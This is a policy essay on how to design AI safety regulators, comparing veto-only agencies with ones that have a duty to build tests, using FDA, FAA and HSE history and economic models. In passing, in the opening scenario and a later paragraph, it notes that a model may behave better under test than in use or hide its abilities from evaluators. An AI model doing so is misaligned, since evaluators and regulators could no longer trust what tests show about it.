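# Blocking Powers and Duties to Promote Safe Practice in the Design of AI Safety Regulators

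## What a safety regulator can be told to do

An AI safety regulator is a public body that a legislature has made responsible for limiting the harm AI systems cause. Few such bodies exist. Proposals for new ones are often modeled on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several of these proposals, including one that the emeritus professor Gary Marcus made to Congress in 2023.

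Any proposal for an AI safety regulator has to settle the regulator's mandate, meaning what the law requires it to achieve and what powers, duties and funding it has. A legislature can grant only a blocking power, which is legal authority to refuse, delay, suspend or withdraw permission to release or operate a product. Or it can add a duty to promote safe practice, which is a legal obligation to make safety easier to achieve, for example by funding research, building tests, publishing standards or giving advice.

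Suppose two agencies review the same new AI model. The developer's tests suggest that the model would give little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but the tests are short, and a model may behave better under test than in use. The first agency's only power is to approve or refuse the model, so it must either decide on weak evidence or wait for the developer to provide better evidence. The second agency has the same power, but it also has a legal duty to develop a test that would settle the question. With luck, its staff began that work a year ago. If they did not, a legislative committee can ask them why.

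It is not obvious whether the second agency would behave differently in any way an outsider could measure. The first agency can get the better test from the developer by refusing approval until the developer provides it. The second might assign its staff to research while the queue of applications grows, or trust a weak test because its own staff wrote it.

### Powers, duties and resources

Powers are what an agency may do, duties are what it must do, and resources are the staff, money and information it uses for both. Legislatures assign these separately, and often unevenly. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of AI safety measures for young people, concludes that safety responsibilities need matching authority, funding and staff. This is more a recommendation than a finding, but many statutes assign responsibilities without the authority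 or resources to match.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has about as plain a duty to promote safe practice as one can find. Under section 11 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE "shall" assist and encourage people working towards safety, and shall arrange research, training and an advice service for employers, workers and government. But it need only make such arrangements "as it considers appropriate". If HSE paid for only one small study a year, it would probably face little more than criticism. An apparently older text of the American aviation statute, *49 USC 40104*, required the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up an information programme for schools and colleges "within available resources", so failing to set one up for lack of resources would not have broken the law.

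American courts will do little to fill such gaps. In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a complaint that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect public land in Utah from off-road vehicles. It held that plaintiffs can sue an agency for failing to act only when the agency has not taken a discrete action that the law requires. Under that rule, a general duty to promote safe AI would be nearly unenforceable. Courts would be more likely to enforce a duty to publish, by a given date, a method for measuring how much a model helps with cyberattacks.

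Congress can rely on the default rule that an agency act within a reasonable time, or it can set a non-binding time frame, a hard deadline, or a penalty for missing the deadline (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Delay*). *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines generally speed agencies up, but modestly. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, which covers rules with statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2012, reports that agencies regularly miss them and sometimes never issue the rule. It treats agency capacity and politics as the two main constraints. These studies are about writing rules. Building a test for something nobody has measured before is less predictable, so a statutory deadline would probably help less there.

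The source of a regulator's funding matters as well as the amount. In *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organise regulators, Carrigan and Poole (2015) report that many scholars think an income of its own protects an agency's independence better than rules against sacking its head. That income often comes from fees that firms pay for inspections or product approvals. Critics fear that the agency then grows dependent on the firms, but Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence of this. Fees are also a poor way to fund a duty to promote safe practice, because application fees tend to pay for reviewing applications, not for developing new safety tests. A legislature that wants a new test has to fund its development specifically.

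### Four kinds of mandate

Two yes-or-no questions sort most agencies: can the body block a product or activity, and must it promote safe practice?

| | No duty to promote safe practice | Duty to promote safe practice |
|---|---|---|
| Can block | The FDA's review of new drugs, taken on its own, decides whether a company may sell. | HSE inspectors can stop dangerous work, and HSE must also arrange research and advice. |
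| Cannot block | The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workplace injuries. | The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology had orders from Congress to develop a voluntary risk framework for AI. |

The FDA fits its cell only when it reviews new drugs. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, the agency also inspects factories, requires further trials after approval, collects reports of side effects and polices advertising. HSE's work is just as mixed, and one description of how it regulates includes both holding lawbreakers to account and encouraging others to carry out research. Safety agencies that only veto are hard to find, so agencies in the two columns differ mostly in degree. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) but has no enforcement powers, belongs somewhere in the bottom row.

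A body other than the regulator may promote safe practice. Cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much to shape the FDA's idea of testing drugs in phases, according to Carpenter and Ezell. So a regulator that can only veto can still use good tests if another body has the money to invent them. The case for giving an AI regulator a duty to promote safe practice therefore depends on whether anyone outside would do the job, and whether the people who read the applications know things about the models that outsiders do not.

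### Promoting safety and promoting an industry

A duty to promote the industry is a legal obligation to help a sector grow or compete. It can be worded almost identically to a duty to promote safe practice, but it affects staff differently. Promoting safe practice can mean developing better tests, which help staff catch dangerous products and clear harmless ones sooner. A growth target gives them a reason to regret every refusal, including the correct ones.

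Carrigan and Poole write that employees of agencies with several goals spend time working out which goal comes first, and that different people settle it differently. The literature uses the term "goal ambiguity" for the room an agency's staff have to disagree about which of its goals has priority. This ambiguity is worst where the goals conflict. For example, officers of the former U.S. Immigration and Naturalization Service had to find and remove illegal immigrants while easing the entry of foreign farm workers, and their morale was low.

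A duty to promote safe practice can cause some of these problems too. Research and advice compete with reviews for scarce experts, and an official who has spent months advising a firm may find it harder to turn the firm down. But research and advice serve the same end as reviews, and Carrigan and Poole count shared information among the benefits of keeping different functions in one agency.

People use "dual mandate" loosely for either combination. The phrase is best known as a description of the FAA, which Congress charged in 1958 with regulating air commerce to promote both its development and its safety, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* After a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, critics argued that the promotional role might be compromising safety. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency "a single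 primary mission: safety", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*.

Congress responded with a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate" in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996). The section made a few small edits to existing law. It put safety and security at the top of the list of public-interest considerations, as the highest priorities in air commerce. It deleted the words "its development and" and shortened "promoting, encouraging," to "encouraging". In a separate provision, it changed a duty to encourage "air commerce" into a duty to encourage "safety of air commerce", which made half of an industry duty a safety duty.

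The U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, in the version current in December 2025, still requires the FAA's head to encourage both "the development of civil aeronautics" and "safety of air commerce". The FAA's *Safety*, a 2013 web page, said that the agency promotes aviation safety and that it regulates and encourages the commercial space industry, whose launches it licenses.

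Most research on dual mandates is about regulators that also develop, tax, lease to or serve the sector they oversee. Poor results at those agencies are only weak evidence against having an AI safety regulator build tests as well.

### Approval before release, control afterwards

In approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, the regulator both requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results, but no permission depended on them, so it was a disclosure rule rather than approval regulation.

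Firms run the trials that the regulator specifies because it can veto a product that lacks the results. The regulator's standard is usually higher than their own, so they run more trials than they otherwise would. A firm with more products coming also wants to stay on good terms with the reviewers. Someone who thinks a blocking power is enough on its own can cite these effects to argue that industry will fund the science if the regulator refuses firmly.

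That works where people already know what to measure. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have extensive statistics on it. Carpenter and Ezell judged in 2024 that the risks of frontier AI were far less well understood. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour, tends to test for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

An agency that approves or refuses products can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a product that the agency should have stopped, and a false refusal stops or delays one that it should have let through. Much of the literature calls these Type I and Type II errors. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives a drug example of each. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that using Vioxx, an FDA-approved arthritis drug, instead of similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths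 from 1999 to 2003. A critic of the FDA estimated that the delay of one heart drug had caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting warn that the second figure had no rigorous method behind it and that they knew of no study confirming or refuting it. The harm from false refusals is often hard to establish because the people a missing drug would have saved mostly never find out, whereas the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue.

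Much regulation applies only after a product is released. An agency can order a recall, fine the firm, or make it report accidents, and courts can award damages. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) distinguishes authorisation before release from withdrawal and liability afterwards, and shows that industries combine them in different proportions. A drug takes twelve years on average to get from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval, while the FAA authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests. The paper suggests that aviation relies less on strict approval than drug regulation does, and more on the threat of liability.

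Authority to withdraw permission is also a blocking power, but it helps only if someone can take the product out of use. Airlines can ground an aircraft, but a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) cannot recall the copies other people have made.

### What would count as a difference

Refusal rates are the easiest thing to count when checking whether the two kinds of agency behave differently, but they are among the hardest to interpret. Firms choose what to submit based on how they expect the regulator to respond, as Carpenter and Ting stress, so an agency that hardly ever refuses may be lax, or may have deterred firms from submitting bad applications. Delay can also be measured, as long as one separates time spent waiting for a decision from time spent on necessary tests.

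A better measure of the agency's work is the quality of its tests, meaning whether they catch the failures that later turn up in use and whether people outside the agency choose to run them. Another is whether firms adopt safer methods without being ordered to, since a duty to promote safe practice should have its largest effect there, if it has any. Accidents matter most, but they are rare, especially the worst ones, so an agency could do its job badly for years before the accident figures showed it.

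AI regulators have produced very little of this evidence so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, so almost none could have a refusal rate. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

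Most of the evidence therefore comes from drugs, aircraft, reactors, oil rigs and ordinary workplaces, where agencies have had decades to succeed and fail. This evidence applies unevenly to AI. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but other companies can retrain an AI model, or wrap it in software that gives it new abilities, once the regulator has seen it. Carpenter and Ezell ask when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval.

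## Models of a regulator that can only approve or refuse

The simplest approval decision involves one product and no chance of learning more about it. The product is safe with probability p. If it is safe, approving it brings a benefit B, and if it is unsafe, approving it does harm H. Refusing it brings neither. The expected value of approval is

pB − (1 − p)H

so society gains from approval when p exceeds H/(B + H).

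Officials feel losses more heavily than those proportions imply, because newspapers and legislative committees blame them when an approved product kills people, while most of the credit for a product that works goes to the firm that made it. Suppose the regulator takes the blame for all of the harm but gets credit for only a share s of the benefits. It will then approve only when psB exceeds (1 − p)H, and its threshold rises to H/(sB + H). *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) recounts an extreme version of this view, held by the economist Milton Friedman, in which regulators worry only about mistaken approvals. In that case s is zero and the threshold is 1, so the regulator approves a product only if it is certain that the product is safe.

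Suppose a safe product brings a benefit B of 10, an unsafe one does harm H of 50, and the regulator counts only a share s = 0.2 of the benefit. Approval is then worthwhile for society if the chance that the product is safe exceeds 0.833, but the regulator requires a chance above 0.962. Approving a product with a 0.9 chance of being safe would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4 to society. The regulator values approval at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2, so it refuses.

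Suppose the regulator also has a test that passes 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 products like this one, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe, so the test passes 855 safe products and 20 unsafe ones. A product that passes therefore has an 855 in 875 chance of being safe, or 0.977. This is above even the stricter threshold, so the regulator approves the product, although its officials fear blame as much as before. The expected value of testing the product and approving it if it passes is 0.855 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 7.55, before subtracting the cost of the test, compared with 4 for an ideal regulator without the test.

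But the regulator has little reason to build the test, which is worth only 0.855 × 2 − 0.02 × 50 = 0.71 to it. If the test cost 3 and the money came out of the regulator's budget, society would gain 4.55 overall, but the regulator would lose 2.29. It probably wouldn't build the test unless the law required it or somebody else paid. The firm might well pay, since the test raises its chance of approval from zero to 87.5%.

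The conclusion changes when the possible harm is very large. With H at 1,000, society's threshold is 0.990 and the regulator's is 0.998. At p = 0.9, approval has an expected value of −91, so any sensible regulator would refuse. The test doesn't help, because a product that passes still has only a 0.977 chance of being safe, and approving everything that passed would lose 11.45 on average. Bolder officials would make things worse. A better test would help a great deal. If it passed 1% of unsafe products instead of 20%, a pass would raise p to 0.999 and the expected value would be 7.55 again. If the worst AI accidents would be catastrophic, the quality of the tests therefore matters more than whether officials are too timid.

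### Deciding when to stop waiting

Regulators can usually wait for more evidence. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) treats approval as a decision about when to stop waiting, with drugs as the main example. In the model, the agency first estimates a drug's danger from what it knows about drugs in general. It then receives evidence continuously, as it might from a clinical trial, and revises its estimate. The evidence reflects the drug's true danger plus random noise, so over time the estimate approaches the true danger and the agency's uncertainty shrinks.

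The agency receives a payoff, A, from approving a drug. A is larger when more people have the disease, when they are better organised and when they have no other treatment. Approval also damages the agency's reputation, in proportion to the drug's danger. Carpenter assumes that the agency can never repair this damage, because even if it recalled the drug, observers would already have concluded that it made a bad decision.

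Waiting postpones the payoff, but approving gives up the chance to learn something that would have changed the decision. The agency therefore waits until the estimated danger is below the acceptable level by a safety margin, which is wide at first and narrows as evidence accumulates. Formally, it approves when the estimated danger first falls to a barrier that rises over time towards δA, where δ is the agency's discount rate.

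The agency in Carpenter's model is risk-neutral, meaning that it does not mind uncertainty for its own sake, but it still holds back products that look good enough on current evidence. This delay does not come from lopsided blame, so an outsider cannot conclude from an agency's slowness that its officials are timid.

In this model, the agency also approves almost nothing immediately. Some products never reach the barrier, so the agency in effect rejects them without a formal refusal. Carpenter notes that the FDA does much the same when it calls a drug "not approvable" and leaves the company free to send more data. Firms that have submitted many products get faster decisions because the agency is less uncertain about them, and this can be true even of a firm with a somewhat worse safety record than average. The agency also tends to approve the first drug for a disease faster than later ones,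 because patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another.

The last of these predictions fails for medical devices. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in regulatory approval than the devices that followed it. Stern also looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published guidance on applications and evaluation. Approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent after the guidance was published, according to Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. One explanation is that an agency facing a new kind of device has to work out how to evaluate it. Carpenter's model leaves this out because it treats the noise in the evidence as fixed. Publishing guidance is a modest way of promoting safe practice, and it seems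 to have sped up approvals in these cases. But nine device types is a small sample, and the FDA may have published its guidance at about the time it had learned enough to go faster anyway.

A better test would reduce noise but would not always speed up the decision. Carpenter repeats a warning from the economist Avinash Dixit that a noisy estimate can reach the barrier sooner because it jumps around more. In such cases, better evidence would make approvals slower and more accurate.

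### Firms that know more than the regulator

In Carpenter's model, firms submit products at a steady rate whatever the agency does. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the firm decides whether and when to submit, and it has a better idea than the regulator of whether its product is promising. It can run up to two experiments, each of which publicly succeeds or fails. At each stage it can submit the product, run any remaining experiment or give up. Experiments and submissions both cost money. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. It would like to approve promising products after one success and unpromising ones only after two, but it cannot tell them apart.

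In equilibrium, the regulator sometimes refuses a product that has had just one success. If it always approved such products, firms with unpromising ones would submit too, and the average submission would fall below the standard unless promising products were common. If it always refused, it would turn away the promising products. It therefore refuses just often enough that a firm with an unpromising product gains nothing by submitting early instead of experimenting again. This means the regulator approves some products it should refuse and refuses some it should approve.

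A large firm can run another experiment cheaply, so a fairly low refusal rate is enough to discourage it from submitting a weak product early. A small firm is more tempted to skip the extra experiment because of the expense, so the regulator has to refuse small firms more often. As a result, when firms submit products after short testing, false approvals are more common among large firms and false refusals are more common among small ones.

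Long testing reverses the pattern. A small firm that pays for a second experiment after its first one failed has spent a lot to keep going. A firm with an unpromising product would usually have given up, so the regulator can approve more readily. More of the bad products it approves will come from small firms.

Carpenter and Ting checked these predictions against FDA decisions, but only for false approvals, because wrongly refused drugs are very hard to identify. They identified false approvals by signs such as serious changes to a drug's label after approval, or its withdrawal in another highly developed country. Among experienced firms' drugs that had gone through long testing, more experience was associated with fewer false approvals, as predicted. In the withdrawal data, a typical increase in experience was associated with a fall of nine percentage points in the error rate, almost the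 whole rate for that group. The calculation leaves out firms that never had a withdrawal, so the effect across all drugs is probably much smaller. The prediction for short testing had less support, as the only statistically significant estimate in its favour came from a group of 18 drugs.

Carpenter and Ting point out that the regulator in their model would make no errors if it knew what the firm knows and could run experiments itself. An error here means a decision that the regulator would have made differently with the firm's information, so even a regulator that makes no errors can approve a product that turns out badly through bad luck. A legal duty to develop tests could give an AI regulator the ability to experiment, but the regulator would also need access to what developers have learned internally about their models.

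### How a veto makes firms test more

In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) work out how much evidence a firm will produce to get past a veto. In their model, the firm pays for research and everyone sees the results, which raise or lower the probability that the product is good. The firm profits from approval whether or not the product is good. At any moment it can do more research, apply for approval or abandon the product.

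Suppose first that the firm can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no. The firm will stop its research as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve. A regulator that weighs benefits and harms equally reaches that point at a probability of H/(B + H), or 0.833 in the first example. At that probability the expected benefit equals the expected harm, so the public gains nothing on average from the approvals.

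If the regulator can instead refuse and wait for more evidence, it will require a higher probability before approving, since it doesn't pay for the research. The firm then has to test its promising products for longer. But because approval now takes more evidence, the firm also gives up sooner on products that are doing badly. A veto therefore makes firms test more, as its supporters say, but only when the results are encouraging. Some of the abandoned products would have turned out well, and the regulator's refusal statistics don't include them.

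The regulator can do better by committing in advance to a standard somewhat lower than it would otherwise insist on. It gives up a little evidence on the strongest products, and in return firms test doubtful ones for longer. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the regulator and the firm prefer this to having the regulator decide as it goes along. This is a good argument for an AI regulator to publish its standard early and keep to it, provided that someone has first worked out a sound one.

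Whether a strong veto benefits society depends on how expensive testing is and how much delay matters. If tests cost nothing and nobody minds waiting, a firm facing a strong veto keeps testing until the truth is clear, and the regulator makes no mistakes. If tests are expensive enough, or delay matters enough, society does better when the regulator has less power and the firm can make its single application. The regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model looks after consumers only, so it ignores the firm's research costs and profits. Whenever research costs anything, firms abandon too many products under every arrangement Henry and Ottaviani compare, and a stronger veto makes this worse.

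A regulator can therefore block too much even if it has no fear of blame, because it ignores the firm's interests. The size of this effect depends on the stakes. If the firm would earn a profit of 10 on top of the public's benefit, society's threshold becomes (H − 10)/(B + H). This lowers the threshold from 0.833 to 0.667 when H is 50, but only from 0.990 to 0.980 when H is 1,000.

The result also suggests that a regulator would get more out of its blocking power if it developed cheap, quick tests and let every firm use them. Such tests bring conditions closer to the case in which a strong veto works best.

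Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, make a stronger case for approval regulation. In their model, the extra evidence that firms produce to meet the regulator's higher standard also reaches consumers, who become more willing to try products and to switch to better ones. They caution that the model leaves out some of the costs of approval regulation, so it does not by itself justify creating an FDA-style regulator in other areas.

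*Certified Safe* (2024) applies the idea to frontier AI. It argues that approval regulation would push developers towards both safer products and effective methods for producing evidence of safety. The models support the claim about products better than the claim about methods, because their firms decide how much to test using experiments whose reliability everybody already understands, and never have to invent an experiment.

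A developer that invents a good test for, say, whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators bears the whole cost, but its competitors can use the test too. A firm regulator might force developers to pool their money, or each developer might wait for another to go first while the regulator refuses them all. A public body could pay for the test directly, though it might not be good at building it. According to Malladi, one practical reason regulators so often leave testing to firms is that tests of new drugs are costly and sophisticated, and automated vehicles are much harder to test than ordinary cars.

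### Fear of being judged in hindsight

In the models so far, the regulator can assign a probability to a product being safe. With a new kind of AI model, nobody may be able to do this with any confidence. Malladi studies a regulator that knows only the range of possible outcomes. Everyone eventually learns how good the product was, and critics compare the regulator's decision with the best decision in hindsight. The regulator chooses the option that minimizes the worst criticism it could face.

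In the first example, the regulator faces criticism of size 50 if it fully approves an unsafe product and 10 if it refuses a safe one. It can also approve the product partially, by allowing it only in some places or by delaying it so that some would-be users go without. If it approves a fraction y, the worst criticism is 50y for harm and 10(1 − y) for lost benefits. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at y = 1/6, and the regulator then faces criticism of about 8.3 whether the product is safe or unsafe. In general, this fraction is B/(B + H), which is 1 minus society's approval threshold.

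In Malladi's model, the regulator delays approval even if no new evidence will arrive in the meantime, because waiting limits how wrong it can look. In Carpenter's model, the regulator waits to gain information. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist, who recalled that his team was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months of review. His supervisor objected that if anything went wrong later, people would say they had rushed it. This is one person's account, and a supervisor who feared only blame for harm might have reacted in the same way.

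Malladi's explanation for delay works only if critics punish both kinds of error and the regulator cannot assign probabilities. If critics punish only harm, the regulator refuses any group of products that might include one worse than what people already have, and fully approves the rest. A regulator that can assign probabilities never does better with partial approval than with a plain yes or no. So if Malladi is right, long delays with no new evidence are a sign that the regulator is under pressure from both sides, rather than proof that it cares only about avoiding harm.

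A better test could help this regulator too, by narrowing the range of outcomes it must consider. If a test showed that the largest possible harm was 10, not 50, the regulator would approve the product for half the market instead of a sixth.

### Do veto-only regulators block too much?

The threshold model supports the common claim that an agency whose only job is to approve or refuse will refuse too much, but only if three conditions hold. First, critics blame the regulator more for harm than for lost benefits. Second, the product falls in the gap between the two thresholds, which runs from 0.833 to 0.962 in the first example. Outside that gap, a blame-averse regulator and an ideal one make the same decision. Third, no affordable evidence would move the product out of the gap. If such evidence existed, the firm would have good reason to supply it.

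These assumptions are about blame and evidence, and they could all hold for a regulator that also had a duty to promote safe practice. That duty would not change s, so the threshold would stay at 0.962. The regulator would have more ways to find out whether a product meets it, provided that the work did not take too many experts away from reviews. A duty to promote the industry is more likely to raise s, because the regulator could claim the sector's successes as its own. A higher s lowers the threshold for every product, including those with poor evidence behind them.

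Critics may also blame the regulator for a share m of the benefits lost through refusals. The regulator's threshold then becomes H/((s + m)B + H), which returns to society's 0.833 if s is 0.2 and m is 0.8. Something like this may have happened to the FDA. Malladi quotes Daniel Carpenter, who wrote in reply to Friedman's view that hardly anyone outside clinical and academic circles criticised the agency for delay before the 1980s. Patient groups later became powerful critics of delay, and drug companies created and subsidised some of these groups. Carpenter recounts that the agency approved the drug ddI quickly after AIDS activists protested at its headquarters during the review.

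Under enough pressure, a veto-only regulator will approve too many products. Suppose that harms from a product take years to appear and are hard to trace, so critics blame the regulator for only a quarter of them, while it gets full credit for the benefits. With B at 10 and H at 50, its threshold for approval falls to 12.5/(10 + 12.5), or 0.556. It would approve a product with a 0.7 chance of being safe, although the expected value to society is −8.

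Carpenter's model leads to the same conclusion through a different mechanism. The agency will eventually accept any danger up to δA, so if lobbying doubles the payoff from approval, it also doubles the danger that the agency will tolerate. The payoff can include the political influence of both the firm and patients. Patients who testify that a drug worked may be reporting a placebo effect, in which case an agency that believes them will overestimate the drug's benefits.

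Malladi's regulator can also be too lenient. If critics blame it for the costs of testing, it gives some approval even to firms that show no evidence. Malladi suggests that this may explain the popularity of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on a limited scale under relaxed rules. The regulator may give some approval even to products that are certain to be worse than what people already have, because doing so lets better firms win approval with less testing.

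Outsiders cannot easily tell whether industry pressure is influencing a regulator. The economist George Stigler argued that when a regulation favours established firms, observers should infer that those firms have captured the regulator. Carpenter's main point is that this inference is unsafe, because an agency with no bias towards industry would still approve products from large, familiar firms more quickly, since it knows more about them. In Carpenter and Ting's model, large firms can also receive more false approvals even without any lobbying.

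Whether an AI regulator was too strict or too lenient would probably depend on the type of harm. It could easily be too strict about models that might help someone carry out an attack, because investigators might trace an attack to the model and from there to the officials who approved it. The same agency could easily be too lenient about harm that builds up slowly across millions of users, since this would be much harder to trace to any one approval, while a developer whose model was refused would complain at once.

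## Models of a regulator with more than one duty

When a law requires a regulator to develop tests as well as review products, the same staff have to find time for both. Economists call this a multitask problem, and the standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measurable work gives the worker a reason to neglect the rest.

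One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' scores on standardised tests. The scores reflect basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers would spend more time on basic skills. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on everything else. The best reward for high scores is then proportional to

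B₁ − kB₂

where k measures how much harder it becomes to teach everything else when a teacher puts more effort into basic skills. If the two compete for the same hours, k is positive and the reward should be smaller. The best reward can even be zero when the scores are perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, k is negative and the reward should be larger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward builders for finishing on time. A builder working for such a reward would take less care over details, and a homeowner can't easily measure that care. These rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. A legislature that sets deadlines for reviewing AI models is in much the same position as the homeowner, because it can count late reviews but can't easily tell whether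 the agency's tests are any good.

### Dividing 100 units of effort

Suppose an agency has 100 units of effort. It spends e₁ on reviews and e₂ on developing tests, and its officials try to maximise

w₁√e₁ + w₂√e₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much credit they get for each kind of work. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The officials do best when the last unit of effort earns them the same credit in either use, which happens when e₁/e₂ = (w₁/w₂)². The last column of the table shows what each split is worth to a public that values the two kinds of work equally.

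| Credit for reviews | Credit for tests | Effort on reviews | Effort on tests | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 94 | 6 | 12.1 |

If officials get half as much credit for tests as for reviews, they spend only a fifth of their effort on tests. The public loses only about 5 percent in the second row and 14 percent in the third, because the extra reviews are worth something too. But if tests were worth twice as much to the public as reviews, the third row's 94/6 split would lose 35 percent of the value of the best split. This case is more worrying for AI, because better tests matter most when the possible harm is very large.

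A legal duty to develop tests changes this split only if it changes the weights or the budget. It might change the weights if a legislative committee asked every year what tests the agency had produced. If that doubled the credit for tests from 0.25 to 0.5, effort on them would rise from 6 units to 20. Halving the credit for reviews would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the weights matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the more general point that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. So a legislature that wants better tests could relax the agency's review deadlines.

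It could also protect a research budget. If the law reserves 30 of the 100 units for tests, the agency in the third row has to raise its spending on tests from 6 units to 30, and the value to the public rises from 12.1 to 13.8. Reserving 10 units would not change spending by the agency in the second row, which already spends 20 on tests.

Extra money meant for tests can also end up funding reviews. Suppose the legislature gives the agency in the second row 20 more units, earmarked for tests. The agency now has 120 units and wants to spend 96 on reviews and 24 on tests. It can do this within the rules by moving 16 of the units it used to spend on tests to reviews, so effort on tests rises by only 4. The earmark works better in the third row, where effort on tests rises from 6 units to 20, but the agency still moves its original 6 units to reviews. For tests to gain all 20 units, the law would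 also have to stop the agency from cutting what it already spends on them.

A protected budget does not ensure that the tests are good. If the legislature judges the research staff by how many tests they publish, it creates a second multitask problem within the research budget, and the staff will probably produce many easy tests.

The example leaves out the time a good test can save in later reviews. An agency that looked ahead would spend more on tests for this reason, without being told to. But its officials may not look far ahead if they expect to change jobs before the test is ready.

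### Officials who care about their reputations

Many civil servants care what other people think of their ability because promotions and later jobs depend on it, and few earn a bonus for each review they complete. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole study officials with this motive. They find that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when the missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders don't know exactly which ones the agency is pursuing.

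In a simple example, each result an official produces is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and ability and luck vary by the same amount. With one mission, outsiders credit half of any unexpectedly good result to ability, so an extra unit of effort raises their estimate of the official's ability by half a unit. With two missions that draw on the same ability, outsiders give each result a weight of one-third. An extra unit of effort on either mission then raises their estimate by only a third of a unit, so the official does less work in total. Effort falls further when the missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders can't tell which one the official is concentrating on, because a poor result might only mean that the official was working on something else.

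This argument against combining reviews with test development is weaker if outsiders see both as parts of one job, keeping dangerous models off the market, because the agency may then lose little focus. A law that names the tests the agency must develop would also be less fuzzy than one that requires it to promote safety. Dewatripont and colleagues also find that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise. A test developer whose name is on a published method can build a reputation among other scientists, whatever the public thinks of the agency's reviews.

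### Neglected goals and agencies that lobby for them

The legal scholar Eric Biber similarly argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies with several goals tend to neglect the secondary ones, especially when those are hard to measure and conflict with a goal that is easier to measure. A forest agency, for example, can measure its timber sales much more easily than the health of the forest.

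In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman propose that when an agency neglects one of its goals, Congress can counter the neglect by giving other agencies more influence over that agency's decisions. Their main case is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams and was slow to take its environmental duties seriously. In 1986 Congress gave fish and wildlife agencies a stronger role in licensing. DeShazo and Freeman argue that the commission then paid more attention to the environment.

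A national standards institute could similarly defend an AI regulator's research, with the right to comment on the regulator's tests and receive a written reply. But one licensing programme is limited evidence, and the commission's duties conflicted more sharply. Protecting fish can mean generating less electricity, whereas an AI regulator's tests and reviews compete mainly for staff time, so it might neglect testing less than the commission neglected fish.

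### Paying people to argue opposite sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision-maker who needs evidence on both sides of a question. It shows that hiring two people to gather evidence for opposite sides can be cheaper than hiring one impartial investigator, if pay can depend only on the decision that follows.

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to tighten a safety rule, loosen it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence on one side costs an investigator 1 unit and succeeds with probability 0.3. If the agency gets evidence on only one side, it changes the rule in that direction. Evidence on both sides cancels out, so the rule stays as it is.

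A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rule changes has a 0.3 probability of getting it after searching one side and 0.42 after searching both. The second search adds only 0.12, so the bonus must be at least 8.3 to make that search worthwhile. At that bonus, the agency pays 3.5 on average for work that costs 2. The investigator also has a reason to hide evidence, because finding evidence on both sides means losing the bonus.

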